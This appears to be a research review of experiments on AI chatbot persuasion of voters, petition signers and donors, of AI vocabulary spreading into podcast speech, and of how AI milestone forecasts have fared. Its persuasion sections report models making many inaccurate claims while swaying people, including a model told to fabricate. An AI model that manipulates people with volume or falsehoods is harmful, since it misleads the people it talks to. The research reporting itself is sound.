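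The models' reliance on facts made their claims less accurate. Across the UK experiments, fact-checking software rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate. When the more persuasive version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, 62% of its claims were rated accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

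The false claims don't seem to have made the models persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but persuaded people no better. In Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, David Rand, a senior author, explains the false claims more simply: a model that has to supply a huge number of facts eventually runs out of good ones.

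### Moving voters

People's opinions of presidential candidates may be harder to change than their views on policy. In a study published in *Nature* in December 2025, chatbots argued for a candidate in three national elections. The US sample had just over 2,300 people. Waldron (2026) reports in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* that two months before the 2024 US election, a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect of traditional ads tested in earlier elections. A pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump.

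Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points. Rand told AFP that roughly one respondent in ten in those countries changed their stated vote, compared with one in 25 in the US, but warned that people may not vote as they say they will. A third of the US effect remained after a month, according to the AFP report carried in The Star's *Studies* (2025). The US effect may be smaller partly because few Americans were still undecided about Trump.

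Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025). This probably made some of them more guarded, so a chatbot that hid its purpose might have had a larger effect. In all three countries, chatbots that supported right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims.

### AI against expert persuaders

None of these results shows how well a skilled person would have done. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) therefore had AI models compete with five groups of people, some of whom could win prizes of up to £1,000. Each listener discussed one of ten UK policies without being told whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The debaters chose the policies they expected to argue best.

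| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift compared with a neutral chat | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random members of the public | None | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | About 13 tournament conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | About 8 paid hours of research and 5 practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 |
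| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching tool let the debaters practise against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the listener, and read what the AI would have said instead. After using it, they made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their gain in persuasiveness was small enough to be due to chance.

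The AI's main advantage was volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to about the debaters' length and speed, it tied with the coached debaters, and its factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. The number of accurate claims was more weakly related to persuasiveness, and listeners could barely tell when their partner was making false ones.

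The setting somewhat disadvantaged the human persuaders, because nobody could paste in prepared text and they couldn't type while waiting for a reply. A campaign worker with a file of ready-made answers might do better. But real chatbots aren't limited to human speed, so the unrestricted comparison is more relevant for predicting what they could do.

In September 2026, the researchers surveyed 2,782 of the listeners again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was not clearly different from zero. The AI's effect was still 1.5 points larger. In the 2025 UK experiments, 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. Repeated conversations might sustain the effect, but these studies didn't test that.

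### From opinions to actions

The same team also tested donations. Listeners received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking with Claude Opus 4.6 or a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI increased the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers increased it by 7 pence. When the listeners got another £1 about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

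Changing an opinion and getting someone to act seem to require different methods. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. Instructing the AI to provide facts about the issue was among the best methods for changing attitudes but the worst for getting signatures, adding 16.2 points compared with 23.7 for a mixture of techniques. The extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported the cause. Forecasters who ask about AI persuasion should therefore specify whether they mean opinions or actions.

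A milestone should also specify whether the audience is free to leave. If only one voter in 100 had a conversation that moved them 10 points, the average shift across all voters would be 0.1 points. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimates that persuading a voter with a chatbot costs $48–74, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. It also estimates that traditional campaigns are much easier to expand.

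People already discuss politics with AI, though not often. Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, found political content in 3.9% of 4.3 million conversations, mostly requests for information or help with documents. Participants in the 2025 UK experiments had to exchange only two messages to be paid, but they exchanged seven on average. That suggests some interest beyond the money, although people who choose to take a survey may not be typical.

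### How "delve" got into podcasts

AI can also influence people without persuading them of anything. Early versions of ChatGPT used words such as "delve", "boast" and "meticulous" unusually often. These words became more common in scientific writing, but that doesn't show that authors adopted them, because authors can paste in a chatbot's sentences. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) identifies 796 words that surged in papers after 2022, but it can't distinguish pasted text from adopted vocabulary. Unscripted speech is better evidence that people have started using a chatbot's words themselves.

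In a 2026 update of their 2024 paper, *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues studied 824,634 podcast episodes. They first had GPT models polish texts that people wrote before ChatGPT, to see which words the models added most. They then used a classifier to keep only podcasts that sounded spontaneous.

To estimate how common "delve" would have been without ChatGPT, the researchers combined other words whose use had followed the same path before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They left out close synonyms because ChatGPT might have affected those too. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, the share of science and technology episodes that contained "delve" was 44% above this estimate. Of the 36 words that the models favoured most, 28 became more common, 13 of them clearly.

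The researchers repeated the analysis as if the change had begun on each of 28 earlier dates, using 18-month windows that ended before ChatGPT's release. They found almost no average change in the favoured words. The increase appeared only when the window reached the release, so a long-running fashion for formal words is an unlikely explanation.

"Delve" has since fallen to 15% below the estimate in science and technology podcasts. Speakers may have started to avoid it once it became known as an AI word, and newer GPT models also use it less. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" have stayed more common.

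The team also ran an experiment with 496 people, who played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The chatbot used one of two words for the same thing, such as "mug" or "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, participants described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time, and only 15 of them had noticed anything odd about its vocabulary. The experiment shows that people can pick up words from a chatbot, but they also pick up words from one another, and it didn't test whether the effect lasts for days.

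A smaller study, *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025), gives partial support. It compared 22 million words of conversational podcasts from before and after 2022. Twenty words associated with AI became about 23% more common on average, while their synonyms barely changed. "Delve" rose by 47%, close to Yakura and colleagues' figure, but the word is so rare in speech that the rise could be chance. "Realm", another supposed AI word, became less common. The increase in "align" may reflect more discussion of aligning AI with human values.

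Other explanations remain. The classifier for spontaneous speech was only about 90% accurate, so the data may include a few speakers who were reading AI-written notes. Many words on Anderson and colleagues' list were already becoming more common before ChatGPT, so ChatGPT may have sped up a change that people had started. It could also have affected the comparison words. Speakers may also have picked up the words from colleagues or articles rather than directly from a chatbot, though this would still be indirect influence if those sources had got the words from a chatbot.

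Claims about broader changes in language need more caution. *Asymmetric Discourse Homogenization on Reddit Was a Text-Length Artifact* (2026) re-examines an earlier report by the same author that AI narrowed the range of conservatives' language on Reddit more than progressives'. The effect disappeared in six million comments under a measure that didn't depend on comment length.

As a possible trend, "delve" does well on independence because nobody at OpenAI seems to have wanted people to say it more often. But ChatGPT didn't invent the word, and its popularity didn't last.

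### Has AI become superhuman at persuasion?

In October 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted that AI would be capable of "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence". He didn't define either milestone in the post, which the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces. "Superhuman" could mean better than the average person, better than a professional or better than anyone.

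AI is now better than the average person at changing opinions in short text conversations. In an experiment in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), OpenAI's o3 model persuaded 66% of human targets, compared with 45% for human persuaders. But in an earlier experiment, people could persuade a program that followed fixed preferences and o3 could not. So o3's success with human targets doesn't show that it is better than people at working out what information a particular listener needs.

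The evidence also supports "better than a professional", but only for debaters and canvassers typing to strangers, and both groups normally work by speaking. No salespeople, negotiators or politicians took part as a group, and a doctor or friend the listener already trusts might be more persuasive than any of them.

Studies have not yet shown that AI is more persuasive than every human. None of the 275 people in the first two expert studies clearly beat the AI, but the debaters had only about 18 conversations each before coaching, too few to identify an exceptional persuader. Persuasion also has no reliable ranking, as chess does, to identify the people the AI would have to beat. A convincing test would first use hundreds of conversations per person to find the best persuaders from several professions. The AI would then have to beat each of them in live spoken conversation, and its lead would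 have to last for at least three months.

Among listeners who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking with people. About half still weren't convinced by the AI, even though the debaters had picked policies they thought were easy to argue for. The results therefore don't support the idea that an AI can talk almost anyone into almost anything.

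Altman's predicted order is correct so far if "superhuman" means better than the average person or the professionals tested, since AI still falls short of people at some ordinary work. The order alone was a fairly safe prediction, because if superhuman general intelligence includes persuasion, it can't arrive before superhuman persuasion does. His claim that persuasion would come "well before" was riskier, and nobody can judge it until superhuman general intelligence arrives. AI began beating debaters in tests that started in October 2025, so if superhuman general intelligence follows in 2027, the gap would be only about two years.

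## How have past milestone forecasts turned out?

Since 2022, AI has reached many well-specified digital milestones earlier than forecasters expected, including some in mathematics that came decades early. Milestones that involve robots, money or other people have often come late or not at all. This record is less reliable than it looks because scorers disagree about what counts and can score early successes long before late ones.

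### Grading the 2016 survey

The 2016 survey of AI researchers is old enough that its forecasts can be checked. For each of its 32 tasks, a scorer has to decide whether AI has done it, and when. Poker was easy to score: in 2019 a program called Pluribus beat professional players, including a World Series of Poker champion, and all three judges on one panel accepted this as meeting the milestone.

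Scorers argued over other tasks. The survey asked when AI would beat the best human players at the computer game StarCraft. One scorer first counted this as done because a program had beaten professionals, then reversed the verdict because the program had beaten one of the very best players only when that player faced heavy restrictions. Another task was to write a sorting program "given only" a description of the goal and some examples. AI could do this by 2021, but its training data probably included such programs, and scorers disagreed about whether that violated the "given only" condition.

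In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander graded the tasks in 2023 and concluded that the researchers had got the overall pace "just right". He counted six forecasts that were too early and six that were too late. A strict count from his table, using the median forecasts, gives eight that were too early (three of them by a year or less), six that were too late and two that were right. By either count, the researchers had no strong bias towards early or late dates.

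A separate scoring in February 2023 used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better. The scorer judged that AI had done ten of the tasks, while the forecasts implied about nine. The researchers' score was 0.21. It would have been 0.26 if all their dates had been 1.5 times more distant, and 0.29 if they had been 1.5 times closer.

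That seems to favour the researchers, but someone who gave every task a flat 30% chance would also have scored about 0.21. The researchers roughly knew how many tasks AI would do, but their forecasts were little help in telling which ones. (The scorer rounded their probabilities down, which probably hurt them a little.)

### The same questions six years later

In the summer of 2022, Grace put the same questions to a new group of researchers, and this time the forecasts did badly. ChatGPT came out three months later, and the judges ruled that it had met five milestones that the researchers had expected to take four to ten years. The researchers also expected AI to master poker in 2027, but it had already done so in 2019.

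Alexander found that nine tasks had come earlier than the 2022 medians. None had come later, but none could have, because he was writing in 2023 and the earliest median was 2024. Eight tasks came before the date by which the researchers had given them a 10% chance, which is better evidence of a problem with the forecasts. With good forecasts, we would expect about three of the 32 tasks to come that early.

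Alexander suspects that many respondents choose a number of years that sounds right for a hard but not impossible problem, and would choose the same number whenever they were asked. Between the two surveys, the typical forecast date moved three years later, halfway between what we would see if respondents had kept the same date and if they had kept the same number of years. The 2016 answers also look suspiciously round, since 15 of the 32 medians were exactly ten years away. If he is right, the 2016 forecasts did well partly by luck.

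The wording of the question also affected the forecasts. In 2016, researchers asked for the year by which AI would have an even chance of doing one image-recognition task said 2020, while those asked for the probability that it would do so by 2026 said 50%. A scorer who used the second set of answers would have found the researchers much too cautious on that task.

Of the 32 median dates from 2016, 28 have passed or fall this year. Nobody seems to have published a full regrading, but these five tasks show how much the results vary.

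| Task | 2016 median | 2022 median | When AI did it | Dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a high-school history essay that would get high marks | 2023 | 2025 | 2023, according to Alexander | Another scorer could find only mediocre essays |
| Prove theorems like those in top mathematics journals | 2066 | 2037 | 2026 | Little, since the task doesn't require writing the paper |
| Beat the best StarCraft players | 2020 | 2025 | Not by 2023 | Whether beating most professionals is enough |
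| Fold laundry as well as people | 2021–22 | 2027 | Not by 2023 | Little, since AI clearly missed the forecast date |
| Compose a song good enough for the US Top 40 | 2026 | 2029 | Feasible or nearly so in 2026 | How much of the leading example people made |

The mathematics forecast was the least accurate. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics, in September 2026, and had solved hundreds of other open problems by October. The 2016 median was 40 years too late, although the researchers had allowed a 10% chance by 2026. Researchers' forecasts haven't steadily improved with experience, either. In December 2024, the median forecast from more than 1,000 researchers for AI solving a problem of that calibre was still about 2054.

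The researchers also put the tasks in the wrong order. They thought that proving such theorems and matching the top competitors in the Putnam, the university mathematics competition, would take longest. AI can almost certainly match those competitors too, given that OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of extremely difficult problems. But the researchers were 90% sure that AI would beat the best Angry Birds players by 2022, and it didn't. The survey's definition of "feasible" requires only that a leading lab could have built a winning program within a year if it had wanted to, and perhaps one could have. But scorers can hardly grade what a lab might have done, so they mostly count public results.

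### Ten predictions for 2026

Cotra's predictions from January 2026 are a cleaner test because they cover a single year. In each of five fields, she chose one task she thought AI had about an 80% chance of being able to do by the end of the year, and a harder one she gave about a 20% chance. She scored all ten in Planned Obsolescence as of 13 August.

| Field | 80% task | Status | 20% task | Status |
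|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Met | Win Slay the Spire 2 as often as a top player with 50 hours of practice | Not met |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party for about 20 | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 | Not met |
| Video | Make a fairly coherent four-minute story from one paragraph | Close | Make a film of over ten minutes that she couldn't easily tell from a festival entry | Not met, but possible by December |
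| Designing games | Make a two-hour visual novel as good as the worst ones that sell | Probably met | Make a much longer or better game that matches an admired one | Not met |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Met | Write a paper that a top journal or conference could publish | Unclear |

Cotra felt AI was reaching her milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted. At that rate, a year's expected progress takes eight or nine months. She judged mathematics well ahead, both kinds of game work a bit ahead, and logistics and video roughly on schedule.

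The number of tasks completed only weakly supports her estimate. Her probabilities imply that AI would complete five of the ten tasks by the end of the year (5 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.2). By mid-August it had completed three, including the visual novel, or four with the mathematics paper. At a steady pace, it would have completed about three by then. Most of the case for "faster" therefore depends on her sense of how easily AI met the milestones, especially in mathematics, and ten tasks are too few to measure a 30% speed-up.

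It remained unclear whether AI had met the birthday party milestone, even though Cotra had listed the tasks involved: finding a date, writing the invitation, tracking replies, and ordering food, a cake and decorations within a budget. AI seems able to do each task, but she couldn't find a public example of an agent doing them all. Of the two AI models she used to help with the scoring, Fable rated the milestone as probably met but unpublished, and Sol rated it as probably unmet. Cotra leaned towards Sol's rating, but added that an agent might manage the party if someone spent more on setting up and running the agent than a child's party is worth. She hadn't specified how much effort the owner could put in.

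She was more confident about the wedding, because plenty of people would pay for an agent that could organise one and she would have expected to hear about the first success.

The prediction about a mathematics paper is hard to judge for a different reason. By August, AI agents had found computer-checked proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions. Cotra had been thinking mainly of the mathematics, but she had asked for a *paper*, which critics doubted the agents could write. She thought that, on a strict reading, the prediction might still stand at the end of the year because AI writes poorly. The person who wrote a question usually knows best what it was meant to measure, but that doesn't help much when the wording and the intention give different answers.

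### Who came closest?

In October 2026, Todd compared several groups' forecasts with about 18 months of progress. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were the main group to be too optimistic, though only slightly. Todd suggests that if they said something would happen in six months, a listener should have expected it in six to 18 months.

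| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most panellists | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026, well above average | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
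| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company | The AI 2027 scenario: $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |

Todd himself also mostly underestimated how fast AI would progress, and he gives two reasons. Progress sped up in 2024, and he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. He also misread low scores. On many tests, going from 2% to 4% is about as big a step as from 10% to 20%, so a model that has just doubled a tiny score may be much closer to a high one than it seems. He still did not foresee the progress in mathematics, giving AI only a 7% chance of solving a problem of Millennium Prize calibre by the end of 2027.

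Most forecasters, including Todd, did correctly expect that AI would not yet have had large effects on GDP or employment.

Other records complicate his conclusion. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports on a survey of forecasts for AI test scores at the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. For OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, forecasters expected 60%, and the result was 72.6%. Their one big miss was on a cybersecurity test, where their forecast was 20 percentage points too low. The forecasts that missed were too low, but some people judged the pace well.

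Public predictions show the opposite error. On the forum LessWrong, jessicata grades a selection of them every year, and by her grades, eight of the 11 about 2025 overestimated AI. One person expected a new agent to replace half of all white-collar jobs within six months. Another expected a score of 75% on the test Humanity's Last Exam, but the best model reached 37.2%.

These results don't really contradict Todd's. He mostly compared numerical forecasts from people asked a fixed question, while jessicata collected predictions people had volunteered. She points out that people who make notable near-term predictions tend to expect a lot from AI. The topics differ too, and a benchmark score can double in a year while half of all jobs stay the same.

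### Overtaken before the survey closed

The LEAP panel, a standing group of experts and superforecasters, provided an unusually quick test of forecasts in spring 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute asked for the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. This horizon is the length of the tasks a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long they take humans. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

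On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. This existing model had already achieved most of the progress that the forecasters expected over nearly eight months.

Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of December implies a doubling about every seven months, the average pace from 2019 to 2025. But for models released since 2024, METR had measured a doubling time of about three months, which would have given roughly 11 hours. The median expert seems to have made the same mistake as Todd, but to a greater degree.

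It is harder to say what the horizon is now. Three rough calculations give very different answers:

- If the week-long tasks that Faisal reports mean 40 hours at 50% success, and the 80% horizon is a tenth of the 50% horizon, as it was for Claude Opus 4.6, the answer is about four hours.
- Extending the Mythos result at the latest doubling time of 3.6 months gives about 12 hours.
- Naam cites an estimate of 26.7 hours for September, which was reconstructed from a general index of AI ability and not measured on tasks.

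All three calculations give results above the panel's forecasts, so those forecasts were very probably too low, but the error could have been small or as large as a factor of eight. In a longer-term forecast, the median expert expected an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the public by 2037. Two of the three calculations suggest that AI has already passed eight hours.

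Forecasters can also overcorrect. In January, Cotra expected a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a range of about 15 to 40 hours. In March, after Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, she raised her guess to more than 100 hours. A 40-hour working week would be at the top of her original range and well below the new figure. However, METR has since changed its tasks, and she doubted that anyone could measure horizons that long.

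### How scoring can flatter or punish

Todd and Cotra both scored forecasts before the deadline, which biases the results toward milestones arriving early. By August, a task that Cotra gave until December could already have been done early, but there hadn't been time for it to be late. The same goes for Todd's revenue and FrontierMath forecasts for the end of 2026. This bias can't explain large misses, like those on FrontierMath, but it may explain small ones, and Todd concedes that his own revenue forecast of $225 billion for the end of the year might prove too high.

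Marking a forecast true or false at a fixed deadline doesn't show how close it came. One prediction that jessicata marked false gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. AI seems to have solved one about nine months later. If so, the forecaster was wrong about the year but much closer than the 1,000 researchers who said 2054.

Grading can also be too lenient. One scorer of the 2016 survey decided that AI could explain its moves in any computer game after ChatGPT explained its Scrabble moves and then described a game it had only been told to imagine watching. Fable at first counted Cotra's four-minute video milestone as met, but when Cotra asked for the best examples, the models found only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming. Scorers who know how capable AI has become may assume that it can do a task nobody has shown it doing.

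People sometimes disagree about what a forecaster meant. In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. He might have meant all lines of code in the world, code that big companies use, or code with economic value. jessicata marked the forecast false because she thought counting lines was meaningless, but a commenter thought lines were a natural reading of "90 percent of the code".

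Judging a forecast by different measures can lead to opposite verdicts. Todd, who relies largely on benchmarks and revenue, considers AI 2027, the scenario of rapid progress that its authors have been grading, one of the most accurate forecasts because events have moved at 70–90% of its pace. Naam instead compared the original scenario with messy everyday requests from real work inside OpenAI and Google, and concluded that its task lengths were too high by a factor of more than 100.

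Hindsight also makes it easy to give too much credit to whoever turned out to be right. Todd names Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as one of the few people who foresaw the progress in mathematics. With hundreds of public figures making bold claims about AI, a few would have been right by luck, so we would need to see all of Schmidt's predictions to tell whether he showed good judgement or was lucky.

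### Does the record carry over?

The early milestones were in mathematics problems, programming tests and METR's tasks, which all exist on a computer and mostly have answers that a program can check. A review published by Open Philanthropy found that forecasters also underestimated progress on benchmarks in an earlier Metaculus tournament with prize money, so the underestimation isn't limited to 2026 or to people with nothing at stake.

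Some digital milestones, including those for StarCraft and Angry Birds, did not come earlier than forecast. Labs have strong commercial reasons to make AI better at programming, but few to win a yearly Angry Birds contest.

Benchmark results don't translate directly into useful work, either. The two models that lead Epoch AI's general index were among those that fell short in Hong's test on Epoch AI's own work, so a forecaster could have predicted the index perfectly and still been wrong about how well the models would do that work.

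The AI companies' revenue grew faster than superforecasters expected, but that revenue comes from millions of people and businesses choosing to use AI. Milestones that require an agent to earn money by itself have been slower to arrive. Suleyman's million-dollar test has already taken longer to pass than his most hopeful guess, and the Manifold traders who doubted that an agent would earn $10,000 by the end of 2025 were apparently right.

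This pattern applies differently to the three abilities here. Predicting odour descriptors from a molecule's structure resembles the tasks that came early, because a computer can score the predictions against a panel's ratings, although people must smell the samples to produce the data. A forecaster might reasonably choose an earlier date for it. There is much less reason to do that for a portable device that recognises smells in a stranger's kitchen, which depends on better sensors and slow data collection, or for an agent that runs a shop for 90 days without rescue. Persuasion in a text chat is easy to test and came quickly, but starting a fashion depends on what other people decide to copy, and there are no past forecasts of that kind to score.

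## How much of the disagreement over dates comes from definitions?

Definitions and wording can move a forecast by decades, but they don't account for all of the disagreement over dates. Sarma and colleagues point out that coworkers who share a background and the same data still often disagree widely. How much definitions contribute is hard to measure, because groups that use different definitions usually also contain different people. The surveys of AI researchers partly avoid this problem by randomly assigning each person a version of the question.

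### A gap of 69 years

In the 2023 survey, 1,714 researchers forecast HLMI and 774 forecast full automation of labour (FAOL). Both groups were random samples of the same pool, so they should have held similar views about AI. Yet the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of FAOL by 2116.

HLMI is about every *task*, while FAOL requires that unaided machines can do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than human workers. For both questions, respondents were told to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service.

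*High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, a post by a former AI Impacts employee, explains that Grace meant "task" to be broad enough to include a whole occupation. On that reading, machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, so HLMI can't come before FAOL. But the researchers have put HLMI first by a wide margin in three surveys.

| Survey | HLMI median | FAOL median | Gap |
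|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The gap is much smaller at the 10% point, where the 2023 forecasts gave 2027 for HLMI and 2037 for FAOL. Counting from 2023, FAOL was 3.5 times as far away as HLMI there and 3.9 times as far away at the median. The change of wording seems to have multiplied the time to both points by a similar factor rather than added a fixed number of years.

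Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the HLMI question asked respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so the FAOL group might have allowed for a war or another catastrophe. The former employee doubts that most people read the questions closely enough for this to matter. Such a disruption would also have to be likely and very long to delay the median by 69 years.

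Some respondents may have thought that FAOL required companies to actually replace their workers, despite the instruction. Sarma and colleagues make the same mistake when they describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. Language models drafted most of their text, but the human reviewers didn't correct the description, so a researcher hurrying through a survey could easily have misread the question the same way.

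Another possibility is that people took "tasks" to be mental and "occupations" to include physical work. The survey gives some evidence against this. The FAOL group had to name an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable. The most common category of answers was computer and mathematical work, followed by science, healthcare, management and the arts. None of these is mainly manual, although healthcare includes surgeons.

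The two groups had also just answered different questions. The FAOL group first forecast when AI could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. The HLMI group first forecast when AI could do four of the survey's 39 tasks, and researchers expected most of the 39 within ten years. Someone who has just thought about folding laundry may imagine "every task" as similar chores, and so have easier examples in mind than someone who has just thought about surgery. Because people in the HLMI group saw different tasks, the former employee suggests using the existing data to check whether those who saw harder ones gave later dates for HLMI, which would show that the examples influenced them. Nobody seems to have published this comparison.

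The former employee's best guess is that the gap is related to what people imagine a task to be. A task can sound narrow and well specified, while an occupation also includes vague responsibilities. If respondents understood the words this way, part of the gap is a real prediction, consistent with AI's record so far, that AI will do well-specified tasks long before it can handle jobs with vague responsibilities.

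The 2116 date deserves little weight. Half of the respondents gave probabilities only for dates up to 50 years ahead, so their later dates come from extrapolating fitted curves. These curves eventually reach 100%, which assumes that nobody thinks full automation is impossible. The former employee is comfortable rounding 2116 to "maybe never". Adamczewski combined the two questions into a single forecast with a median of 2073, but most reports on the survey mention only 2047.

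### A year or a probability?

The format of a question can change the forecast date even when the definition stays the same. The median date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 2040 among respondents who gave years for set probabilities, and 2057 among those who gave probabilities for set years.

The difference between the two question formats is larger than some differences between groups of people. For example, respondents who did their undergraduate degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest. The earlier surveys also found a format effect of about 20 years, and Grace and colleagues give the two formats equal weight. The format can't explain the gap between HLMI and FAOL, since both questions used both formats. But two surveys with identical definitions could produce dates almost two decades apart just because one asked for years and the other for probabilities.

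### What the expert panel means by AGI

The LEAP panel's definition of AGI, from its spring 2026 survey, is easier to meet than HLMI in some ways and harder in others.

| Clause | The panel's AGI | The survey's HLMI | Easier to meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Non-physical tasks in mainly non-physical occupations | Every task | AGI |
| Share of tasks | At least 90% of the useful ones in each occupation | All | AGI |
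| Human standard | The 90th-percentile professional, as of 2025 | "Human workers" | Probably HLMI |
| Cost | Up to five times that of human labour | Less than that of human workers | AGI |
| Stage | Commercially available | Feasible | HLMI |
| Settlement | More than half of the panellists agree that it exists | No vote | Probably HLMI |

The first clause excludes plumbing and most cooking. But the system has to beat the 90th-percentile professional in *every* mainly non-physical occupation, so falling short in just one could delay AGI for years. Within an occupation, the system can fail at up to a tenth of the tasks. For example, an AI lawyer could be hopeless at questioning witnesses if that was a small enough part of the job.

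The cost limit probably matters less. If the cost of AI work halved every year, it would take about 2.3 years to fall from five times the cost of human labour to match it.

The vote could cause a longer delay, because panellists may not agree that AGI exists until well after it does. People already disagree about whether it has arrived. *Alan's conservative countdown to AGI*, a website that tracks progress towards its author's own definition, quotes two declarations from March 2026 that it had. One was by Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, and the other by Mark Gubrud, who proposed an early definition of the term in 1997. Neither was applying the panel's definition, but the panellists could also disagree, because they will have to judge a large number of occupations, probably without complete test results for all of them.

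The experts gave an 80% chance that the panel will agree before 2100. Assuming it does, their median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying by 80% gives overall chances of roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of agreement before 2100, with a slightly earlier median year of 2047.

These dates are surprisingly late. The experts' median is three years after 2047, though we might expect it to be well before then. The panel's definition of AGI excludes physical work, allows some failures and lets the AI cost more than people do. The panellists also answered two and a half years after the survey, following rapid progress. The vote and the high human standard may explain part of the difference. The panel's economists and policy researchers may also expect slower progress than AI researchers do.

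Forecasters may also be responding to a general idea of human-level AI and paying little attention to the clauses of the definition. Even the Forecasting Research Institute is inconsistent about them. A footnote to its results describes the milestone as beating "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical tasks, which is a different standard from the 90th percentile.

### A Turing test and a model car

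Metaculus's question about general AI has much more concrete rules. Barnett (2020), in *When will the first general AI system be devised*, asks for one system that can meet four conditions, which Manifold reprints for its own traders. The system must:

- pass a two-hour Turing test, with text, images and audio, against judges who are trying to expose it;
- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari racing car, or something equivalent, by following instructions;
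- score at least 75% in every subject, and 90% on average, on a large set of exam questions;
- solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in a programming test on the first attempt.

The system also has to be unified enough to do things like report its progress on the car, so a developer can't simply bundle four specialised programs together.

The rules don't limit the system's cost or require anyone to sell it. One success is enough for the car, so a robot that usually fails could still pass. That may matter, because in July 2026 Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 screwed in a light bulb only 36% of the time, according to *Alan’s conservative countdown to AGI*. A credible statement from the developers can also settle the question without a demonstration.

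In October 2025, the median forecast was October 2033. By a later count in 2026, the Metaculus median was 8 November 2030, with a range from March 2028 to October 2036. That is about 20 years before the LEAP experts' median, though neither definition is clearly harder to meet. Only the Metaculus definition requires a robot, but the LEAP definition requires superiority in every non-physical occupation, a commercial product and a majority vote. The forecasters differ too, so we can't tell how much of the 20 years comes from the definitions. Asking the same people both questions, in random order, would help to separate the two effects.

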